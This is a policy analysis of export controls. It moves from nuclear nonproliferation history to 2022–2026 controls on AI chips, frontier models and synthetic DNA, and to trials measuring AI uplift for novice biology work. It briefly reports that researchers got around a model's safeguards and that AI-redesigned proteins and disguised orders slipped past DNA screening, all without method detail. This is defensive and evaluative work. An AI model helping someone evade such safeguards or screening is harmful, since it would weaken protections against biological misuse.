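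*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) extended the argument to civilian help, using more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced security threats. If that relationship is causal, export controls aimed at a few sensitive plants miss much of the help that contributes to proliferation. But a government that already wants the option of building weapons has its own reasons to sign civilian agreements, so that motive could explain both the agreements and the weapons programmes.

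Other scholars doubt that civilian programmes are so dangerous. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a nuclear energy programme gives a state more technical capacity but also makes a parallel weapons effort easier to notice, and gives the state more to lose from sanctions, since it may depend on foreign fuel and equipment. *Supply to Deny*, published in the Journal of Global Security Studies, argues that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance has overshadowed how supply has helped nonproliferation.

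### Programmes that failed from within

A different explanation for the small number of nuclear states is that many governments run difficult projects badly. In *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, Hymans (2011) used Tito's Yugoslavia to argue that civilian cooperation can even hold a weapons project back, because it gives talented scientists opportunities to leave. In a later book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he argued that rulers who govern through personal loyalty tend to interfere with the scientists and engineers the work depends on.

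Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) examines why Iraq and Libya failed to build nuclear weapons. Montgomery draws on both authors and on statistical work by others to argue that personal dictatorships, other than military ones, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. Iraq spent billions of dollars on its programme without producing a weapon.

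Mismanagement is easier to recognise once a programme has failed. Pakistan's programme was also poorly managed. Its plutonium and uranium teams competed in damaging ways and Khan had little oversight, yet Pakistan got the bomb. So bad management cannot be the whole explanation for why programmes fail, but it is a serious alternative to export controls in the cases that defenders of controls like to cite. If Libya's government could never have run an enrichment plant, stopping its imports prevented less than it seemed to.

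The two explanations can also work together. In his MIT interview, Kemp accepted that technical barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse. A government that can't manage research at home could instead buy a finished plant and hire people to run it, but export controls make that difficult. The controls should therefore matter most for badly run states.

### What would have happened without controls

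What the controls achieved depends on how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without them. One possible baseline is the forecasts of the 1960s. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. He based this on a secret study which, according to Asterisk, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

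China and Israel had the bomb by then, India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built its weapons later. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, never built the bomb. All four had centrifuge programmes by 1973, so a lack of technology can't explain why. The forecasters had assumed that countries able to build the bomb generally would, which was wrong for these four. The gap between the forecasts and today's nine nuclear states therefore cannot measure the effect of export controls.

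Governments also took other steps against proliferation at about the same time. After India's test, the United States renewed its guarantees to allies and the suppliers issued their guidelines. Membership of the NPT had grown from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. Governments later imposed sanctions, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Because these measures overlapped, the timing of events cannot show which one mattered, and there are too few nuclear states for statistics to help much.

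It is also hard to judge whether the controls worked when governments had weak motives to build nuclear weapons. Montgomery notes that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany never got beyond exploring the idea, and that Brazil and Argentina pursued it only to a limited extent. He thinks each government lacked a clear reason to continue. Export controls might have influenced such governments by making the project look slow and expensive, but a government that quietly decides not to start leaves little evidence of its reasons. Montgomery also asks whether controls could have the opposite effect, because restricting a piece of equipment might lead other countries to think it is worth having.

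### What happened to CoCom

The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc provides evidence about how export controls perform over time. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated the embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. They agreed on lists of military and dual-use technology to withhold, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

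Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, found that officials who wanted a short list of controlled items repeatedly ended up with a longer one. Soviet civilian industry supported the military, so it was hard to tell which exports were harmless. American officials moved from controlling finished products towards controlling the know-how to design and make them, which has even more civilian uses. Presidents also tightened controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan. Members of Congress publicised sales that appeared to have helped the Soviet military, so officials learned to keep doubtful items on the list. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

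Enforcement weakened over the same period. Members could ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s CoCom granted thousands of them a year. When the United States asked for more, other members did too, and some ignored the rules altogether. Toshiba, a Japanese manufacturer, refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. It then joined Kongsberg, a Norwegian firm, in a sale that helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union also had about a thousand intelligence officers stealing foreign technology.

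Some estimates exist of the delay that CoCom caused. In 1978 Maurice Mountain thought that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, though he had directed the Defense Department's export control work and so was judging a policy he had helped to run. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Philip Hanson, who wrote a detailed study of Soviet technology imports, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

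Lind and Mastanduno doubt that anyone can isolate the effect of export controls on the Soviet Union, because Soviet factories were so bad at using the foreign technology they obtained. Montgomery found that Khan's customers also struggled to use foreign technology. These difficulties can make the controls look more effective than they were.

CoCom's history is more relevant to the dual-use list than to the trigger list. Few firms sell reprocessing plants, which are on the trigger list, and almost no industry besides nuclear wants one, so there is less pressure to make exceptions and less temptation to add similar goods. Accurate machine tools, which are on the dual-use list, are made by many firms and have many ordinary uses. The nuclear suppliers have also managed their lists more carefully than CoCom did, by removing or clarifying entries that caught too much. But CoCom's members agreed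 on who the adversary was, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group includes both Russia and the United States, and its members often disagree about which buyers to worry about.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran bought its first centrifuge designs from Khan in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. It recognised that these centrifuges were poor, but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Foreign governments then used what they had learned about the equipment to sabotage it, most famously with Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Still, by 2022 Iran was very close to having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

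Iran is not known to have built a weapon, and it is unclear how long it would now take to build one. Governments generally resort to bombing a programme when other measures have not stopped it, so the damage from the strikes of 2025 and 2026 is not evidence that export controls work. Nineteen years passed between Iran's first purchase and its announcement in 2006. The controls may have contributed to that delay, but so did the bad design, political decisions in Tehran and Khan's unreliable supplies.

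North Korea chose the better of Khan's two centrifuge designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, after which foreign suppliers had little left to withhold. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Montgomery concludes that Khan's network did not bring the test forward, although the centrifuges have since helped North Korea build a larger arsenal. North Korea still has nuclear weapons in 2026, and export controls are unlikely to change that.

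### Prevention, delay, cost and warning

Whether the controls worked depends partly on what counts as success. They might have stopped a state from getting the bomb, slowed it down, made the attempt more expensive, or given other governments warning. The evidence is better for some of these effects than for others.

| Possible effect | Strength of the evidence | Best evidence for it | Main reason for doubt |
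|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Weak for capable states, moderate for the rest | Libya never had a working enrichment plant | Intelligence agencies found the shipment, and Libya ran its programme badly |
| Delay | Moderate | Iran's slow progress after 1987 | Poor designs and management also slowed it |
| Cost | Moderate that costs rose, weak that this changed decisions | Libya's reliance on a chain of middlemen | Budgets are secret, and determined states paid |
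| Warning | Strong for states that buy abroad | Pakistan's inverters, North Korea's tubes | False alarms, and governments that did not act |

The claim that the controls prevented states from getting the bomb has the least support. No capable and determined state is known to have given up because it couldn't import equipment. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for sensitive nuclear help from the 1960s onwards, and both refused. Kroenig treats this as a case where the lack of a supplier mattered, but Egypt might have found another way if it had wanted the bomb as much as Pakistan did.

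The case that the controls cause delay is stronger, and even critics of the controls accept part of it. Jenkins reads Kemp as conceding that controls force a state to develop centrifuges for itself and spend time solving the problems that follow. On Kemp's figures, this takes about two years for a state with competent engineers. It could take much longer for a state without them, but then the state's own failings would explain part of the delay. A delay of a few years can still matter if other governments use the time. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all changed course on nuclear weapons after a change of government or circumstances.

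The controls very likely raised costs, since a buyer who needs front companies, several workshops and a false cargo description pays more than one who can order from a catalogue. But the extra expense seems to have discouraged few governments that were already committed to getting the bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said that his people would eat grass or leaves if they had to in order to get it.

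The strongest evidence that the controls worked is for their role in giving warning of secret nuclear programmes. Khan's customers used the same parts, so discovering one programme helped intelligence agencies to recognise the others. The interception of the ship BBC China depended on following parts from the factory. Controls help to create warning signs because buyers who have to hide their orders behave differently from those who don't. These signs are not always interpreted correctly, as the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes showed.

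Governments also have to be willing to act on them. In his introduction to the book containing Kemp's chapter, editor Henry Sokolski writes that the United States failed to act on its intelligence about Khan and responded very late to what it knew about North Korea's enrichment. A stricter export list would not have helped in either case.

Monitoring trade also gives warning only if the buyer needs something from abroad. A state that makes simple centrifuges at home, as Kemp thinks most states now could, places few foreign orders for anyone to notice. Governments then have to rely on inspectors, informants and satellites. Analysts probably found Kangson, a suspected secret enrichment site in North Korea, partly because of the heat it gave off.

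## Controls on AI chips, AI models and synthetic DNA, 2022–2026

Researchers in AI governance have borrowed from nuclear export controls, although scholars still disagree about how much those controls achieved. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects ranging from wartime secrecy to the design of the IAEA. Several of these works identify the specialised chips used to train AI models as a chokepoint in AI development.

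### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

The critics Hatz cites think the two technologies are too different for the comparison to help. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital, hard to detect, and developing quickly and unpredictably. Private organisations do much of the research, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

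Hatz replies that much of this literature doesn't depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some authors use nuclear history as a warning. Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos, and concluded that a leading AI developer could not rely on secrecy to keep its rivals far behind. Others borrow concepts such as deterrence, or use past proposals to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously. One such proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

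This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of warnings and ideas, but it doesn't help someone who wants to copy a particular control. If a government restricts chips because restrictions on enrichment equipment were useful, chips need to resemble that equipment in the ways that made the restrictions useful. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, modelled on Atoms for Peace, depends partly on such a resemblance. Participating countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and together withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. Hatz notes that critics could call a club of technologically advanced states unfair, as they have the nuclear regime.

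### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

A developer trains an AI model by running large amounts of data through thousands of chips, which gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Besides chips, this takes data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is the easiest of these inputs to govern, for four reasons:

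- **Detectability.** Training a leading model takes a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- **Excludability.** A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas it is much harder to restrict access to data or algorithms.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can measure and verify computing power, much as IAEA inspectors account for plutonium.
- **Concentrated supply.** A few firms dominate the design of advanced chips, their manufacture, and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

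Governments can restrict AI chips themselves, as they restrict fissile material, or the machines that make them, as they restrict enrichment equipment. Large AI data centres use more power for their size than centrifuge plants, which makes them easier to find in that respect. But a single chip is much harder to detect than fissile material, because it emits no radiation and looks like other electronics.

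Sastry and colleagues also recognise that trained models are easy to share. Anyone who obtains a model's file can copy it. A bomb uses up its fissile material, so a state that wants ten bombs needs about ten times as much material as one that wants a single bomb. Chip controls therefore have most of their effect before a model exists. After that they can limit how many people run it and how fast, but a small group that wants to misuse it may need very little hardware.

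The amount of computing power needed for a given capability also falls as algorithms and chips improve, while physics fixes the minimum amount of fissile material for a given bomb design. A chip threshold set in one year may therefore be too high a few years later. Sastry and colleagues list falling compute requirements among the limits of their approach, along with small specialised models that could be dangerous without much training. Developers can also use chips they don't possess by renting them in another country and accessing them over the internet.

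### Chip exports to China

The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and exports for certain supercomputers and chip factories. The controls define chips by their performance, as the nuclear dual-use list defines lathes. A revision in late 2023 required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the buyer operated.

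For several years officials refused by default to license exports of such chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this default with case-by-case review for some of them, including Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but a generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce supply to American customers or exceed half the quantity sold to them for domestic use. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China also incurred a 25 per cent tariff.

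These conditions protect American supply and revenue at least as much as they prevent misuse. Nuclear suppliers also had commercial motives, but they required buyers of listed items to accept international inspection. Buyers of H200s do not have to let inspectors see what they train.

Chinese officials were a bigger obstacle to these sales than American ones. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October 2026, about 2 per cent of its revenue according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In November the company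 said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. More advanced chips remained banned.

A chokepoint control depends on the buyer wanting the item. Beijing accepted a short-term shortage of good chips because it wanted Chinese firms to make their own. The American controls may therefore have encouraged the Chinese production that would make the controls ineffective, though nobody can say how much of that production China would have pursued anyway.

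### Renting chips in other countries

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips in the early 2020s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* links this to Chinese demand. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Officials controlled the movement of goods, and these chips never went to China.

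A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips for a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong number about 800 times that. In 2026 the US therefore treated a fairly small rented cluster as a risk while allowing bulk sales of the same chip to approved Chinese firms.

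The new rule also deals with exporters who avoid suspicion by asking few questions, a weakness of catch-all controls. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters must now obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre does not provide enough, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Most exports of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now also need licences.

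The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress had not passed, which would have given the bureau power over such services.

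### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

Some chips reach China illegally, but estimates of the scale vary widely. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. Nvidia said the diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and undetected diversion is hard to estimate from the known cases.

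The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way to verify their location. This could be an inspection of the data centre, a declaration by the company, or a location signal from the chip. In March 2026, the industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. But around the start of December, Nvidia announced that foreign firms renting out its chips would have to use its software, which can track the chips' location.

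Location tracking for chips would close a gap that nuclear export controls left open, because officials rarely knew where a lathe went after its first delivery. Tracking would reveal a diverted chip but could not switch it off. It also would not show who was using a chip over the internet, so it could not replace the rule on renting. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March for accepting "periodic" audits, because a data centre that knew when auditors were coming could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is reasonable. The IAEA makes some inspections unannounced or at short notice for the same reason.

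By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. None of the three had yet become law.

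### Whether the chip controls have worked

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argued that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. It gave three reasons: widespread smuggling, developers' growing ability to improve models without more computing power, and the importance of getting AI into wide use. The third concerns economic competition and matters little to a government that only wants to prevent serious harm. The first two are more damaging to the case for controls, because they mean a country can evade the controls or need fewer of the chips they cover.

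Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly capable model at much lower cost than its American competitors. Like Kemp's centrifuge cases, the example shows that controls did not stop a skilled developer, but it does not show how much faster the developer would have moved with better chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies.

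In May 2026, American government evaluators judged one leading Chinese model to be about eight months behind the best American ones. In July they found another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The controls may explain some of this gap, but so could talent, money and the Americans' earlier start. Cold War officials had the same difficulty estimating how far CoCom had set back Soviet electronics.

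Chatham House recommends layering controls so that a country has to get around limits on training, model use and cloud access at the same time. The US government had already tried to control models directly.

### Export rules reach the models

The first attempt, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, officials did not think any existing model met the criteria. The rule exempted published weights and any unpublished model less powerful than the best published one. These exemptions follow the substitution rule, since refusing a buyer one model achieves little if the buyer can download a better one. The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and formally withdrew it in November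 2026.

The second attempt went much further. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer, about its new models Mythos and Fable. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use the models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave access to their full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

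Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identify two legal grounds for the letter:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Existing export regulations allow officials to inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

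Officials can use the second power to warn a firm that does not suspect its customer. They normally use it for particular buyers or destinations, but here they applied it to every foreigner. The lawyers found two other steps unprecedented. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, although it had previously considered only weights or source code. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, contrary to advice it published in 2009, 2011 and 2014.

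On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A customer with employees in Canada had sued the department, claiming it had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case in July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no court decided whether it had.

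American export rules therefore covered access to frontier models for less than three weeks in 2026, through an unpublished letter to one company. The government has not given up the legal theory behind the letter and could use it again. But licensing is poorly suited to such access. A licensing officer can spend weeks reviewing the sale of a lathe, whereas a popular AI model answers huge numbers of requests a day from people whose nationality the developer may not know. The dispute ended with commitments about monitoring and safeguards, which a developer can apply to individual requests.

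### Synthetic DNA

Chips come early in the path to a harmful act. Someone has to use them to train a model, and someone else has to get help from that model and then carry out a project in the physical world. Some biological projects need synthetic DNA at that later stage. Companies make it to order from a genetic sequence sent as text and deliver it by post. Laboratories use it constantly in work on vaccines, crops and basic biology. The concern is that someone could order DNA that encodes a dangerous virus or toxin without having a sample.

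Many providers therefore screen their orders, usually in two ways. In sequence screening, software compares the order with the genes of regulated pathogens and toxins, and refers close matches to an expert. In customer screening, the provider checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the sequence, much as a licensing officer does for an export.

Most official rules on screening have been voluntary or have depended on research funding. The US Department of Health and Human Services first issued guidance for providers in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded scientists would buy only from providers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early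 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for providers.

British guidance published in October 2024 asked providers and customers to follow similar practices but did not require them to. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers in the European Union to screen orders and customers for products of concern. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

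When screening is voluntary, a buyer refused by one provider can try another that may not screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, has put their share of world capacity at about 80 per cent. If so, how hard it is for a malicious buyer to get an order filled depends largely on the providers with the other 20 per cent. Providers also can't see when another provider has refused a customer. In July 2025 the White House called in its AI Action Plan for a way for providers to share information about suspicious customers, which would do much the same job as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's refusal notices.

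### Benchtop machines and indigenous production

A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesiser from a catalogue and make DNA on site, so no provider receives an order to check. A state that made its own centrifuges likewise avoided outside suppliers, but building them took engineers and years of work.

Governments can also control the machines that make synthetic DNA. The Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods, already lists automated synthesisers above a certain performance level. In its 2023 guidance, the American government also asked manufacturers to check who buys the machines and to build sequence screening into them. Most machines need chemical supplies, which gives the manufacturer some influence over the customer after the sale. But export controls do not cover sales within a country, and a machine may pass to another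 owner after its first sale.

Current machines have technical limits, and turning DNA into a working virus takes considerable laboratory skill. But cheap and capable machines would still weaken screening by providers, as home-built centrifuges weakened the trigger list.

### Whether screening holds when model safeguards fail

Supporters of DNA screening argue that it would still work if someone got past an AI model's safeguards or downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer no longer controls its use. The provider examines the order and does not need to know whether the customer learned what to order from a textbook, a colleague or an AI system.

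The argument is sound if the two barriers fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model safeguards miss 20 per cent of harmful requests and screening misses 10 per cent of dangerous orders. If the failures are independent, 2 per cent of attempts get past both. But a model that helps a person plan an experiment might also help them get past the screening. If screening misses 50 per cent of orders from people with such help, 10 per cent of attempts get past both. Someone who uses a model without safeguards faces only the screening, which would miss half of their orders.

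In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. The software's developers then updated it, and it caught about 97 per cent of the versions that the researchers thought most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have worked. The study shows that AI can weaken a physical control, and that those who run the control can repair it if they learn of the problem first.

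More ordinary screening failures may matter as much. In an FBI-approved test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 providers, and 36 filled them. Turning the pieces into a virus would have required further skilled work, but the result suggests that a 10 per cent miss rate was optimistic for screening at that time.

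Screening also can't stop harmful projects that don't use synthetic DNA. Some dangerous organisms exist in nature or in laboratory collections, and chemical weapons and cyberattacks involve no DNA. Screening can therefore back up model safeguards against some biological projects if nearly all sellers take part, but it can't replace them.

### Chips and DNA on the five tests

| Test | Advanced AI chips | Synthetic DNA |
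|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes for training a leading model, but much less so for using an existing one | For some biological projects only |
| Hard to replace | Partly, since a developer can rent chips, use older ones or improve its algorithms | Partly, since a laboratory can buy its own machine or use natural samples |
| Few sellers | Few designers and manufacturers, but many resellers and data centres | Many firms in many countries |
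| Distinguishable from civilian demand | Poor, since the same chips run ordinary services | Good for close matches to listed pathogens, poor for ambiguous sequences |
| Visible attempts | Good for large data centres, poor for small shipments and rentals | Good where providers screen and keep records |

Chips are well suited to export controls because their supply is concentrated. A government that persuades a handful of companies and their home countries to cooperate can restrict new production almost everywhere, which nuclear suppliers could never do with machine tools. But the buyer's purpose is very hard to judge. A cluster that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that trains a harmless model, and the developer may not know beforehand what the model will be capable of. The controls therefore rely mainly on the buyer's nationality, and were written to slow a rival state. They offer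 little protection against people in any country who misuse an existing model.

Synthetic DNA has too many sellers for a few governments to control, but an order for it can reveal a dangerous purpose more clearly than an order for a lathe or a chip. Few customers have a good reason to want the genes of a regulated virus, and providers can ask those few to explain, so screening need not obstruct most legitimate research. Yet chip exporters face binding rules with criminal penalties, while the United States and Britain have left DNA screening largely voluntary.

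## Which steps AI assistance makes easier, 2024–2026

A developer can limit its safeguards to the bottleneck steps of a harmful project only if it knows where people get stuck and whether its model would help them there. Most of the public evidence comes from biology. In 2024 the research institute RAND compared written plans for biological attacks by teams with and without a large language model. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a model. These early studies are now mainly of historical interest, since they used much weaker models than today's and nobody had to carry out the plans.

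### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps inexperienced people with the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and that most were short or had ten participants or fewer. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

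Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Staff assessing the samples did not know who had used AI.

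| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated afterwards | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

AI access made no significant difference to the main outcome. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in cell culture success was not quite statistically significant across all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The second result is less reliable because participants decided whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned, and having AI may have affected their decision.

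### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more completions in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

The researchers had planned for many more people to finish, about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group. Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual completion rates, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If AI had really raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only 36 per cent of the time. For a rise to about 17 per cent, it would have found one 73 per cent of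 the time.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. The estimate probably also depends heavily on the easier tasks, where more people succeeded, so it may not hold for the hard ones. The 1.4 can't be multiplied across three tasks to get a larger overall effect. Using the same model, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks.

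The trial cannot show that AI made no difference, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for these novices, models and tasks. Even at the top of the estimated range for the main outcome, only about one in six people with AI would have finished.

The study also gives some evidence about where novices got stuck. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people than expected completed cloning and virus production. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but did slightly worse at finishing the cloning task. The models therefore helped most visibly with steps that many people could already do, which does little to raise the overall chance of success.

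The trial also left out some steps. Active Site provided a working laboratory and the materials, simplified the cloning and kept the tasks separate. A real project could fail at any of the steps the trial left out, or in combining the ones it tested.

### Computer tasks and laboratory tasks

Novices gained much more from AI when they worked at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The study's 57 novices used several of the same models as Active Site's participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), so better models can't explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. The first ratio measures accurate answers and the second measures finished laboratory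 work, but the gap suggests that tests of knowledge are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

Novices may also fail to use a model's full ability. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took and novices with AI scored 28 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent without a human. Some of the gap between novices with AI and models alone reflects newer models, but some is probably due to people asking the wrong questions or not recognising a good answer.

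Active Site saw similar problems. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's abilities and participants' skill in using it. These trials may understate the risk from people who have months to learn, or who use tools others have built around a model.

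### What developers concluded about newer models

By late 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial using that year's models. The most detailed evidence about those models comes from the companies that make them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

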